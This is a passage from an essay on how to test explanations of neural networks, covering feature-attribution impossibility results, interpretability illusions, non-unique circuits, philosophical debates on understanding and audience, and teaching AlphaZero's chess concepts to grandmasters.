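Someone who has been refused a loan may want to know whether a higher income would help. People often use SHAP scores to answer such questions, and take a positive score for income to mean that a higher income would raise the model's estimate. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such inferences can be no better than guessing.

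Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and another popular method, Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a set of comparison inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model's output is the sum of separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get on its own.

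The proof is easiest to follow for a model that uses only income. The two properties force income's score to equal the output for this applicant minus the average output for the comparison applicants. If both are 0.5, the score is zero. Two models might both output 0.5 at this income, with the output rising steeply around that point in one and falling steeply in the other. Each can still average 0.5, depending on its outputs for much richer and poorer applicants. Income then scores zero in both models, so nobody can tell from the score whether a pay rise would help. Changing a model's outputs for applicants with very different incomes can produce any other score in the same way, without changing its outputs near this applicant's income.

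Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on any test that uses the scores to choose between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with income or that it falls. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that rise, that the test accepts "rises". Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that fall, that the test rejects "rises". For any such test,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

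A person who ignores the model and rejects "rises" 30 per cent of the time already reaches the limit, with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3.

Both quantities in the theorem are worst cases, so the scores might still work for most models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

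*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the theorem as a result about highly complex models, and gives a separate proof that attribution fails even for simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. This description understates the theorem, because Bilodeau and colleagues' counterexamples consist of a few straight segments. They also showed that the score had the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the polynomials in a one-variable family.

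Their remedy is to test the model directly. To find out whether it responds to a watermark covering ten pixels, one can change those pixels many times and watch the output. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 per cent of sensitive models and raise no false alarms. The SHAP scores are accurate about what they measure, but they don't imply an answer to the applicant's question.

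Other explanations imply answers, but the answers are reliable only for familiar inputs. Researchers often simplify a network before they interpret it, for instance by compressing its activations to a few dimensions. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the simplified version still behaves like the original. Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open in order to close it correctly. It does this with attention, and they compressed the numbers that determine where it attends.

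With only four dimensions left, the compressed version made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the compressed version often disagreed with it. The compression seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer details that the network needed for new patterns.

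A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues forced the network to attend to one earlier bracket at a time, the simplified version matched the original on every test except sequences nested more deeply than any in training. On those sequences, the original got about 75 per cent right and the simplified version did slightly better.

They found a similar gap in larger models trained on the programming language Java. Compressing a single attention head reduced agreement with the original on repeated names to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in languages the model had not seen. But deeper nesting in Java made no noticeable difference, so a new kind of input doesn't always expose the problem. All the models were small, and the experiments simplified only one part at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger gaps.

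It is also useful to test an explanation on inputs that the model gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examined circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand and with automated methods. Most preserved the model's correct answers but did not adequately account for its mistakes. If a model sometimes adds incorrectly, a circuit that always gives the right sum is a poor explanation of its behaviour.

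### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. A standard analysis reported brain regions that predicted social emotions. The paper describes similar results from feature attribution, probes and even causal analyses, which have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

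Sparse autoencoders are a widely used tool for breaking activations down into features, which a language model can then label and score. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the scores for features from random transformers were surprisingly similar to those from a trained one. One possible reason is that text has a lot of structure and a random network passes much of it on. A feature of a random network might respond reliably to place names. The label "place names" would then be correct, but it would not explain anything the network had learned.

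Both papers recommend comparing explanations with what the same methods produce when there is nothing to find. This comparison works best if the explanation predicts something specific. When researchers replaced Haiku's features for Texas with features for California, for example, the model output "Sacramento". Changes inside a random network will often alter its output too, but one would hardly expect them to produce that answer.

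A model's written reasoning needs a separate test. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, warn that it may be plausible without being tied to the computation behind the answer. If the reasoning comes before the answer, researchers can edit it and let the model continue. Suppose a model reasons through 36 plus 59 and they delete the carried 1 from its working. If the model relies on that step, it should answer 85. If it still answers 95, it may have ignored the step or noticed the mistake, and they would need further edits to find out which. Editing an explanation written after the answer tests nothing, because that text cannot have affected the answer. Haiku's explanation about carrying came after its answer, so researchers could test it only by changing the activations behind the sum.

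### Many circuits for one behaviour

Competing explanations can pass the same strict test equally well. Méloux and colleagues could try every possible circuit in their XOR network because it had only two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits that gave all the right answers with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations as a set of logic gates that were consistent with its activations.

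They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places where each might be implemented. They found 159 placements with a perfect score under intervention, including at least one for each algorithm. When they widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

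Some of these explanations are compatible, since two circuits can each be sufficient for XOR. But the evidence supports both, so it can't establish which method the network uses. Part of the reason is that each explanation is tested only by interventions on the parts it names. A harder test would have each explanation predict the results of interventions designed for its rivals. Méloux and colleagues suggest a step towards this, which is to require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving any component out. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough.

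Training a network on several logic gates at once also reduced the number of valid explanations, although there was no clear further drop after four gates. This gave some hope that large models, which learn a great many tasks, would have fewer valid explanations, but research from 2026 has mostly weakened that hope. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a language model can have several circuits that share few connections and all closely reproduce the same behaviour. A large network contains so many possible circuits that some of them must add up to nearly the same result. If the model scores its answer clearly above the alternatives, the small differences between these results do not change the answer.

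*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that searches of Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters could return different circuits when the inputs varied, even though the circuits were interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

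The results also depend on the size of the components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) studied five models on six tasks, with 1,000 examples. Circuits made of large components, such as attention heads, stayed much the same from one example of a task to the next but overlapped heavily between tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied from example to example. A diagram labelled "the addition circuit" may therefore show components the model also uses for other tasks, or components it uses for only a few sums.

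Sun and Toneva propose testing whether two models share an algorithm, which can be done without first settling on one explanation, even if nobody can describe the algorithm. Their method alters parts of each model that its behaviour does not depend on, then compares the models' activations. On a task of spotting the indirect object of a sentence, similarity averaged only 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

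CUP\* does not require an explanation to be unique, and de Regt accepts that chemists use conflicting models of the same mixture for different purposes. Méloux and colleagues consider a similar pragmatic view, on which several explanations are acceptable as long as they support prediction and control. Accepting several explanations is reasonable for someone who wants to predict a model's answers, but it is less helpful to an engineer who wants to remove a dangerous ability, because disabling one circuit may leave another that does the same job.

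### Hu and colleagues' principles

Results like these make it hard to know what a given experiment establishes. Hu and colleagues draw on the history of neuroscience to propose five principles for inferring a mechanism. Applied to the circuit that takes Haiku from Dallas to Austin, they would look like this:

1. Treat the choice of part as a hypothesis. Finding one neuron that responds to Texas does not show that single neurons, rather than patterns across many neurons, are the right unit.
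2. Distinguish information that is present from information the network uses. A probe might read "Texas" from activations that play no part in producing "Austin".
3. Distinguish having an effect from having a particular role. Removing some features may spoil the answer without showing that they stand for the state.
4. Distinguish the roles of the parts from their organisation. Even if some features stand for Texas and others for "capital", one still has to find out how the answer depends on each.
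5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, and revise the choice of part if necessary. The circuit might work for other states, or reappear in another model with different neurons.

They add that every such inference depends on how researchers take their measurements, as the disagreement over setting neurons to zero illustrates.

The distinctions between presence and use, and between effect and role, matter most for testing fit. Hu and colleagues illustrate the distinction between effect and role with zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region stops a finch from singing, but after permanent damage to the same region the bird recovers its song. The sudden loss probably disturbs other regions, so the silencing result alone would be misleading about what the silenced region does. Neural networks can also have the opposite problem. When researchers disable an attention head,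 later components sometimes make up for part of the loss, so the head looks less important than it was. The XOR swap is a better test of a role because it replaces one meaningful value with another, and the explanation predicts a particular answer.

When an explanation includes a diagram with arrows, its fit depends partly on whether the model is organised as the diagram shows. Experiments on mice preparing a movement show how to test this. When researchers silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced it in both halves, activity did not recover before the mouse had to respond. Together, the results suggest that each half could restore the other, which neither experiment would have shown by itself.

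The search for what stays the same concerns how far an explanation's fit extends, and the fit of Friedman and colleagues' compressed models did not extend far enough. Choosing a part mainly means choosing a representation that suits the phenomenon. None of the principles concerns the people who will use the explanation. The principles help researchers avoid claiming more than an experiment supports, but a test of fit also needs a score, and Hu and colleagues set no threshold for success.

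### Can a false explanation give understanding?

An explanation that people can follow is unlikely to score perfectly on every intervention. Some philosophers and computer scientists consider this a serious objection to surrogate models such as LIME's linear formulas. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019, in a passage that Páez quotes, that explanations of this kind "must be wrong". She reasoned that if an explanation agreed with the model completely, it would equal the model and nobody would need the original. Boris Babic and colleagues wrote in 2021 that surrogates offer only "ersatz understanding", because the reasons they give may not be the actual reasons behind a prediction.

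Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalization objection. He accepts that a surrogate computes something different from the original model and that its predictions sometimes differ. He argues that this does not prevent it from giving significant understanding, because the same is true of many respected scientific models.

His main example is the ideal gas law, which treats gas molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the law gives a pressure of 0.985 atmospheres. The more accurate van der Waals equation, which allows for molecular size and attraction, gives 0.981. In a one-litre container the two give 24.6 and 22.1 atmospheres, so the ideal gas law is about 11 per cent too high. Students still understand gases better after learning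 the law, and physicists know where it becomes inaccurate.

Fleisher thinks good surrogates have the same virtues. They are simple enough to use, they direct attention to one causal pattern among many, and they set unimportant influences to zero, which shows people what they can ignore. LIME helped researchers discover that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. LIME's formula correctly identified what the classifier relied on, even though the classifier does not work like the formula. Fleisher admits that a bad model can be simple too, so he treats these virtues only as evidence, to be weighed with how well the surrogate predicts.

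De Regt similarly requires empirical adequacy rather than truth. Páez agrees, and thinks a surrogate only has to be "true enough", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski hold a factive view, on which someone lacks understanding if they draw incorrect conclusions about what would happen under other conditions. Páez objects that many such conclusions cannot be checked by experiment, so it is hard to insist that they be true.

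This objection has some force for theories of nature, but much less for neural networks. If a surrogate implies that a higher income would have changed the decision, anyone with access to the model can enter the higher income and see whether the decision changes. Páez also argues that nobody can verify the values in a network's hidden layers, but researchers who have the weights can record every one of them. It is therefore practical to require that conclusions about a neural network be true, at least when they concern particular changes.

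*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) describes a dilemma that Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz have raised: an explanation of a modern network must give up either some accuracy or its usability. Oh answers that approximate explanations can support scientific understanding if researchers state their limits and test them. However, he is mainly interested in what models reveal about nature. An approximate explanation of a medical model might suggest a cause of disease, and doctors could confirm that cause in patients even if the model had never relied on it. The doctors would have learned something true about the disease, but the explanation of the model would still be false, so it would not help someone who wants to understand the model.

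Any simplified explanation must be wrong somewhere, as Rudin says of surrogates. Even the circuit for modular addition leaves 5 per cent of the variation unexplained. The errors matter only if they concern the phenomenon in question. When LIME sets the influence of an animal's fur to zero, researchers can change the fur and see whether the classification changes. The zero is a harmless idealisation if the classification rarely changes and a mistake if it often does. Both sides could accept this test. They would still disagree about whether the understanding comes from the whole surrogate or only from the true claims people extract from it, but that would not affect the score.

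The same test shows that a surrogate can explain little. LIME's formula has no parts that correspond to parts of the network, so researchers can't use it to predict what happens when they change an activation. It may explain why the classifier called this husky a wolf, but not how the network detects snow.

### Just-so stories

In his review of de Regt's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khalifa objects that a just-so story, an explanation made up to fit known facts, could satisfy CUP. Such a story can be easy to use, agree with all existing observations and never contradict itself. Khalifa adds that de Regt makes the problem worse by treating adequacy as a value rather than a strict requirement.

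Haiku's account of carrying the 1 is a good test case. Any schoolchild can understand it, and it is internally consistent, so it passes if adequacy covers only the model's outputs. Requiring it to succeed under intervention would help, but not every intervention would show that it is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues' "9 plus 9" swap, for instance, is compatible with carrying. Researchers have to choose interventions for which the account and its rivals predict different results, such as the "1 plus 2" swap.

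People can also amend an explanation after it fails a test. They might say that the model does carry, but that a backup mechanism took over during the experiment. This reply could be right, since networks sometimes compensate for damage. But the amended explanation should have to predict the results of new interventions, such as one that also disables the supposed backup. If it makes no new predictions, explaining away the old failure should not count in its favour.

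Researchers may also search through many explanations and report the one that fits. Suppose an explanation with no merit has an even chance of correctly predicting the result of each of ten interventions. Its chance of predicting all ten correctly is 1 in 1,024. If researchers test 1,000 such explanations whose results are independent, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one gets a perfect score. Testing that explanation on ten new interventions would almost certainly expose it, because its chance of passing again is only 1 in 1,024.

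With these precautions, intervention tests answer most of Khalifa's objection. An explanation that passes must have made risky predictions about results its author did not already know. The difficulty that Méloux and colleagues found remains, because an explanation can succeed under intervention without being the only good one. In the XOR network, two different algorithms had perfect scores, and with only four inputs there were hardly any new cases to try. Neither algorithm is a just-so story in Khalifa's sense, because each predicts what happens when the network changes.

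The requirement also makes de Regt's account narrower. Khalifa's review discusses a puzzle about a flagpole and its shadow. Given the height of the sun, one can calculate the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, or the reverse. Most people think that only the first calculation explains anything, but de Regt accepts that in some contexts the shadow explains the pole. This would fail an intervention test, since lowering the sun lengthens the shadow without changing the pole. A value in a network that a probe can read but that later layers never use is like the shadow.

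De Regt deliberately allowed explanations that do not mention causes, and some explanations of networks are of this kind. For example, a network can add modulo 113 with a single frequency partly because 113 is prime. A mathematical proof can test this explanation, but changing the network's activations cannot. Intervention tests suit claims about how a network computes its answers, and it is reasonable to require them for those claims but not for every explanation.

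## Whether an explanation's value depends on its audience

An intervention on a network has the same result no matter who reads about it, but an explanation that passes the test may still help one person and not another. A reader without trigonometry, for example, can use the dials for modular addition but not the formula. If de Regt is right about understanding, the formula is worth much less to that reader than to a mathematician. The argument for this runs as follows:

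1. An explanation is valuable because it gives people understanding.
2. People gain understanding from an explanation only if they can use it.
3. Whether they can use it depends on their skills and background knowledge.
4. So an explanation's value depends on its audience.

The argument applies only to the value that comes from understanding. If an explanation were also valuable for being true, that part of its value would be the same for everyone.

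### Lemons and vitamin C

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, use the history of scurvy to show why people want explanations as well as facts. In the eighteenth century the naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons were an effective remedy, and in 1797 the British navy introduced a daily ration for every sailor. The remedy then kept failing for more than a century, and nobody knew why. Boiling the juice to preserve it or storing it in copper had made it much less effective, and West Indian limes had replaced Mediterranean lemons. The failures made sense only after chemists identified vitamin C in the 1930s, which also led to cheap synthetic supplies.

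Boge and Mosig conclude that understanding typically makes people better at acting than factual knowledge alone does. This is good support for the first premise, but the example also shows that an explanation can benefit people who don't understand it. A sailor who took the synthetic vitamin didn't need to know any biochemistry to benefit. Similarly, a patient benefits if an engineer uses a circuit diagram to find a fault in the software that reads the patient's scan. The explanation's value therefore depends on whether someone in a position to act can use it, even if that person isn't the one who benefits.

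Some empiricists think explanations have scientific value only because they help people make accurate predictions, and that anything else they offer is comfort or convenience. In his review of de Regt's book, Khalifa complains that de Regt does not say why this view is wrong. The view makes little difference to the argument about audiences, because people can't predict anything from an explanation they can't use.

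### Explanations that nobody understands

Hempel would have objected to judging explanations by the understanding they give. As de Regt recounts in *From Explanation to Understanding* (2019), the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed in 1962 that a complete explanation connects its subject, in a comprehensible way, to what people understand. Hempel answered that words such as "comprehensible" concern "the psychological or pragmatic aspects of explanation", because they apply differently to different people. Carl Craver, who writes about mechanisms in neuroscience, also holds that there can be explanation without understanding.

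Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, apply this view to neural networks. They argue that making an explanation more complex never makes it less of an explanation. On Hempel's account, for example, an explanation is a deduction of the phenomenon from particular facts and at least one law. If someone replaces a law with twenty that jointly imply it, the deduction is harder to follow, but it is still a deduction. Similarly, adding parts to a description of a mechanism makes it more complicated, but it still describes a mechanism.

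Erasmus and colleagues discuss a network with 18 layers that a hospital used to sort mammograms into four categories of breast density. Suppose it classifies a patient's tissue as dense. They say one can explain this classification by listing every weight in the network and the numbers that make up the image, and adding the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. No radiologist could follow the list, but in their view the radiologist would have an explanation and lack only understanding.

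Erasmus and colleagues accept that understanding varies, and that a radiologist may not understand an explanation that an engineer understands. Their remedy is "interpretation", which means turning an explanation into one that is easier to understand. For example, replacing the formula for modular addition with dials is an interpretation. They disagree with the argument about audiences less than it first appears, because they hold that something can be an explanation whoever reads it, even if it is useful only to some readers.

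Páez replies that the thesis of Erasmus and colleagues is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means the causes themselves, because every output has causes whether or not anyone can describe them. He argues that it is false if the thesis means that people can always give a true description that explains the output. He mistakenly claims that nobody can verify a network's hidden values, but he also points out that Hempel required laws to be general, whereas a list of weights describes a single trained model. This is a good objection to using Hempel's account for neural networks. Mechanistic explanations don't need laws, so Erasmus and colleagues can keep their thesis for those.

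In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez argues that researchers should aim at understanding instead of explanation in the traditional sense. Besides doubting whether explanations of networks can be true, he gives two reasons that concern the people who use the networks. First, novices in the sciences can expect to become experts and master the best explanations in their field, but a doctor or parole officer who uses a model is not expected to become a computer scientist. An explanation that only computer scientists can follow may therefore never be of use to them. Second, people have to decide whether to act on a model's output, and this depends on their goals, resources and tolerance for risk, so two doctors who understand a system equally well may reasonably trust it to different degrees.

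These are good reasons to aim for understanding but weaker reasons to give up on explanation, because users still need something accurate to understand.

### Structure that is really there

Some interpretability researchers share the objectivists' view that an explanation should be judged only against the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network that has learned to handle new cases contains structure researchers can discover. They define how well an explanation fits this structure without mentioning a reader. An explanation is faithful, on a given range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it implies at each layer match the network's activations there.

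They also require mechanistic explanations to be "ontic", meaning that the parts they mention really exist. They contrast these with explanations meant to make a phenomenon easier to understand or predict, which may use idealisations that correspond to nothing in the model. By this standard, a linear formula from LIME is not a mechanistic explanation, however much it helps a user.

Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that the best explanation depends on what concepts the person interpreting the network already has and what they want to do. Somebody who wants to steer a model roughly in one direction can manage with a less precise explanation than somebody who has to guarantee its safety. The shortest description isn't always the best either. A compressed computer file contains the same information as the original in less space, but it generally gives people no more understanding.

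De Regt can be right that an explanation's usefulness depends on its audience even if, as objectivists hold, its correctness does not. Whether an explanation is faithful depends on the model, but there may be many faithful explanations, as in Méloux and colleagues' XOR network, and which of them is most worth having depends on what the user needs.

### Knowing an explanation and being able to use it

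Khalifa rejects de Regt's view that understanding requires a special skill. In a 2012 passage that Páez quotes, Khalifa claims that philosophers can capture everything important about scientific understanding with ideas about "the epistemology of scientific explanation", the study of how people come to know explanations. On his view, understanding a phenomenon means grasping what explains it, and grasping is much like scientific knowledge.

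Suppose a student has memorised the formula for modular addition and can describe the experiments that support it, but has no idea whether the network's mistakes are likely to be off by one. On de Regt's account, the student does not understand how the network adds. Khalifa could respond that the student knows the formula is true but has not grasped it, because grasping includes seeing what follows. He and de Regt would then agree about the student, but for different reasons. Khalifa could instead say that the student does understand, at least a little. Understanding would then be easier to achieve, but it would no longer be what an engineer most wants from an explanation, which is to know what the network will do when something changes.

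Khalifa's view also allows for differences between audiences. Erasmus and colleagues point out that, on his account, whether someone grasps an explanation depends on that person's psychology. They think the same is true of Michael Strevens's account, which holds that people understand a phenomenon when they grasp a correct explanation of it. The conclusion about audiences therefore requires only that some people can grasp an explanation that others can't, and doesn't depend on de Regt's theory of understanding.

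Few people would deny that an audience's skills and background make some difference to an explanation's value, but how much they matter in practice is an empirical question. Researchers could largely ignore the differences between audiences if almost anyone could learn to read an attribution graph in five minutes, but if reading one took a degree in mathematics, it would be useless to most of the people whom a model affects.

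### Giving an explanation and giving understanding

De Regt allows for explanations that nobody understands. Lawler reads him as saying that an explanation gives no understanding when it lacks intelligibility. The wording of CUP supports this reading, because it requires intelligibility in addition to an explanation. That requirement would be redundant if every explanation were intelligible.

Lawler also finds passages in which de Regt calls understanding the product of explanations. Taken literally, these passages imply that every explanation produces understanding, which contradicts CUP. She suggests that he may mean only that explanations can produce understanding. This weaker claim fits his account better, since the same explanation can give understanding to one group and not to another.

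In his review, Khalifa complains that de Regt sometimes uses CUP to decide whether something is an explanation at all, as when he discusses the flagpole and its shadow. Khalifa would have expected de Regt first to use whatever theory of explanation suits the phenomenon to identify an explanation, and then to use a criterion such as CIT1 to test whether it gives understanding.

This division limits what the contextual account can test. Suppose a bank gives a rejected applicant a correct circuit diagram of its loan model, and the applicant can't answer any questions with it. A test based on CIR would give good evidence that the diagram has not helped this person understand the refusal. It would not show that the diagram fails to explain the refusal, since one of the bank's engineers might use the same diagram to explain it. De Regt and Dieks's account can therefore test whether an interpretability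 explanation gives somebody understanding of a model's behaviour. To test whether it explains the behaviour, researchers need a separate standard, such as success under intervention for claims about how a network computes.

If a law required banks only to explain their decisions, and a court adopted Erasmus and colleagues' use of "explain", a bank could comply by sending the applicant a file with millions of weights. A requirement to help applicants understand the decision would rule this out. But a bank could try to meet that requirement with a simple, false story, so a sensible law would have to require an explanation that is correct and that applicants can use.

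### Phlogiston and the charge of subjectivity

De Regt argues that CIT1 provides an objective test of intelligibility, since other people can check whether scientists meet it. He is responding to the worry that a standard that changes with the audience is not a standard. If calling a theory intelligible only meant liking it, scientists could make any theory intelligible by becoming fond of it.

His example is the theory of phlogiston. In the eighteenth century, many chemists thought that everything flammable contains phlogiston and releases it into the air when it burns. They reasoned that a candle in a closed vessel goes out because the air has become saturated with phlogiston. They could draw such conclusions without calculation, and de Regt considers it plausible that the theory was intelligible to them. A modern chemist who knows that phlogiston does not exist can agree that the theory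 was intelligible to them, because this is a claim about eighteenth-century chemists and, if true, is true for everyone.

The same episode shows where dependence on an audience becomes a problem, because the audience determines both whether the theory is usable and how much a failed prediction matters. Metals gain weight when heated to a powder in air, which is awkward for phlogiston theory, since they are supposed to lose phlogiston. The chemists knew this but did not consider it fatal, because they were mainly interested in the qualities of substances, not quantities. De Regt takes this as evidence that standards of understanding vary with context, and argues that the theory gave its users at least some understanding.

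A test of interpretability explanations should not let the audience decide whether a failed intervention matters. If a company's engineers could dismiss one as unimportant, they could approve almost any explanation. Users may decide how much precision they need for their purpose, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow, but they should do so before they see the results. Whether the explanation is precise enough should then depend on how the network behaves.

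*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) makes the audience explicit by defining interpretability relative to a "target entity", which may be an expert, a group of people or an idealised user. It derives measurable conditions from assumptions about this entity. The user it considers in detail has a fixed vocabulary and limited time. A model is interpretable for this user if each word has the same meaning in the model as it does for the user, the model's outputs depend only on concepts in the user's vocabulary, and the model combines these concepts in ways simple enough for the user to reason about.

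One can check whether "size" means the same for the user and the model, for instance, by enlarging an apple in a picture. If the user's size rating goes up, the model's should too. Each condition gives a measure of how far a model falls short of it. These measurements are objective, since anyone who accepts the assumptions about the user can calculate the same result, but other assumptions lead to a different, equally consistent theory. Only a study of real radiologists could show whether they resemble the assumed user closely enough for the result to apply to them.

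### Who may choose the audience

Whether an explanation works for a given audience is a matter of fact, but the choice of audience can determine the result. Suppose the engineers who built a bank's loan model use its circuit diagram to answer 18 of 20 yes-or-no questions correctly, while loan applicants using the same diagram get 11 right, about as many as they would by guessing. If the pass mark is 15, the bank can control whether the diagram passes by choosing which group to test.

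Developers tend to choose an audience like themselves. Páez cites Tim Miller and colleagues, who wrote in 2017 that many AI researchers build explanations for themselves rather than for the intended users, and called this "the inmates running the asylum". Testing an explanation only on the researchers' colleagues would not reveal whether it suits the intended users.

CUP contains no rule for choosing an audience, though the philosopher Carlos Zednik comes closer to providing one. According to Erasmus and colleagues, his account sets out the kinds of knowledge that different stakeholders ought to have about an opaque system. The choice of audience then depends on what people are owed or need, which cannot be determined by measuring their abilities.

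Boge and Mosig add that an explanation's success generally depends on the aims of both the person who gives it and the person who asks for it. These aims can conflict, as when a bank wants an applicant to accept a refusal and the applicant wants to know what would change it. If success depended only on the bank's aim, a soothing explanation could succeed without telling the applicant anything useful. It therefore seems fair to give priority to the aims of the person who asked.

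A reasonable rule is to start from a decision and test the explanation on the people who have to make that decision. Applicants decide whether to apply again, radiologists decide whether to overrule a classification, and engineers decide whether a model is safe to release. Each group needs answers to different questions, so the same explanation may pass when tested on engineers and fail when tested on applicants, without contradiction. Whoever runs the test should name the group and the decision in advance, and should choose ordinary members of the group, because at least one engineer can probably read even a very obscure diagram well.

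### The same evidence for patients, clinicians and data scientists

If audiences differ as much as the argument assumes, developers may need several versions of an explanation. In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes them. It starts from a model's estimate of whether a person has diabetes or is at risk of a stroke, and the SHAP scores for that estimate. For each audience, one language model plans the text, a second writes it and a third checks it. Patients, clinicians and data scientists get different texts based on the same estimate and scores.

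| Version | Average length in words | US school grade needed to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 162 | 12.1 |
| Clinician | 151 | 17.1 |
| Data scientist | 232 | 15.7 |

The school grades come from a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Patients got the easiest text, but it was written at grade 12, the last year of secondary school in the United States, so many would still find it difficult. Their version also left out the measured values, such as the exact blood glucose level.

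Adapting a text for an audience can introduce errors. In one case about strokes, a draft for the patient listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons the model had predicted a stroke, although both had lowered the model's estimate. The writer had not changed the scores, but had put all the important factors under one heading about why the model gave its answer. A patient would have found this simplified version easy to use even though it was wrong. The checking model detected the mistake and sent the draft back.

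Three other language models ranked the texts from 14 systems. Musicco and colleagues' versions ranked highest for patients and clinicians, while simpler systems came first for data scientists. Fifteen people, five from each audience, also took a survey. Each saw only the texts for their own group and rated statements such as "I understood the factors influencing the model prediction."

Nobody in one group read another group's version, so this does not show that the same explanation works differently for different people. It also measures how well people think they understand, which Trout and Keil give good reasons to distrust. One of the statements for patients was that the text would help them understand their own health. The SHAP scores explain a model's estimate, and the diabetes model was right only 68 per cent of the time, so a patient who agreed might have misunderstood what the text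 was about.

A more informative experiment would give all three versions to all three groups and ask everyone the same what-if questions. If skills and background matter as de Regt supposes, the groups should do best with different versions. If every group did best with the patient's version, developers would need only one text, and the audience would matter much less than the argument implies.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

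Developers can also leave an explanation's content unchanged and train the audience to use it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with some of the world's best chess players. AlphaZero is a program that taught itself chess without human examples and plays better than any person. The researchers wanted to know whether it uses ideas that people don't have, and whether people can learn them.

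The researchers looked for these ideas in AlphaZero's activations. When AlphaZero analyses a position, it compares possible continuations and selects one. The researchers recorded the activations at each step of the selected continuation and of some worse ones. They then searched for lists of numbers, mostly zeros, that could be used to score the activations so that the selected continuation scored higher at every step. They treated each such list as a concept, assuming that it represented something AlphaZero selects moves to achieve or avoid.

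Most of the concepts this method finds could be familiar to people or useless to them. Schut and colleagues removed familiar concepts by comparing activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from human games, and keeping only concepts that contained information specific to AlphaZero's games. They filtered out useless ones by testing whether another AI program improved at relevant positions after seeing examples of the concept.

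A grandmaster could not use a list of numbers, so Schut and colleagues looked for positions in which the same concept guides the best plan. In one position, most players would use a rook to continue the attack on Black's king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and takes pressure off the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

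Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gives the scores of four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, in a chess study. The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the same concepts, and finally tried new positions.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
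|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but the tests were small. Each player saw between 36 and 48 positions over the whole study, and their percentage scores are consistent with tests of 12 positions for three of them and 16 for the fourth. If so, the fourth solved only one more position after the teaching than before, and the four together went from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 52, a difference that chance alone would not often produce.

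Other causes of the improvement are harder to exclude. The positions after the teaching were different from those before it and may have been easier. The players may also have improved because they had practised, or because they had realised that the researchers were looking for surprising moves. A control group that studied ordinary positions for the same length of time would have helped separate these effects from the teaching. The preprint also describes a lesson that failed.

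The test resembles CIR in one important way, because the grandmasters had to apply what they had learned to new positions, and memorising AlphaZero's earlier moves would not have been enough. But the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, and a world champion can find a good move for their own reasons. To check whether the players had grasped the concept, one could ask them where it stops applying, for example by moving a single pawn so that the direct attack becomes the better plan.

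### Training people or simplifying the explanation

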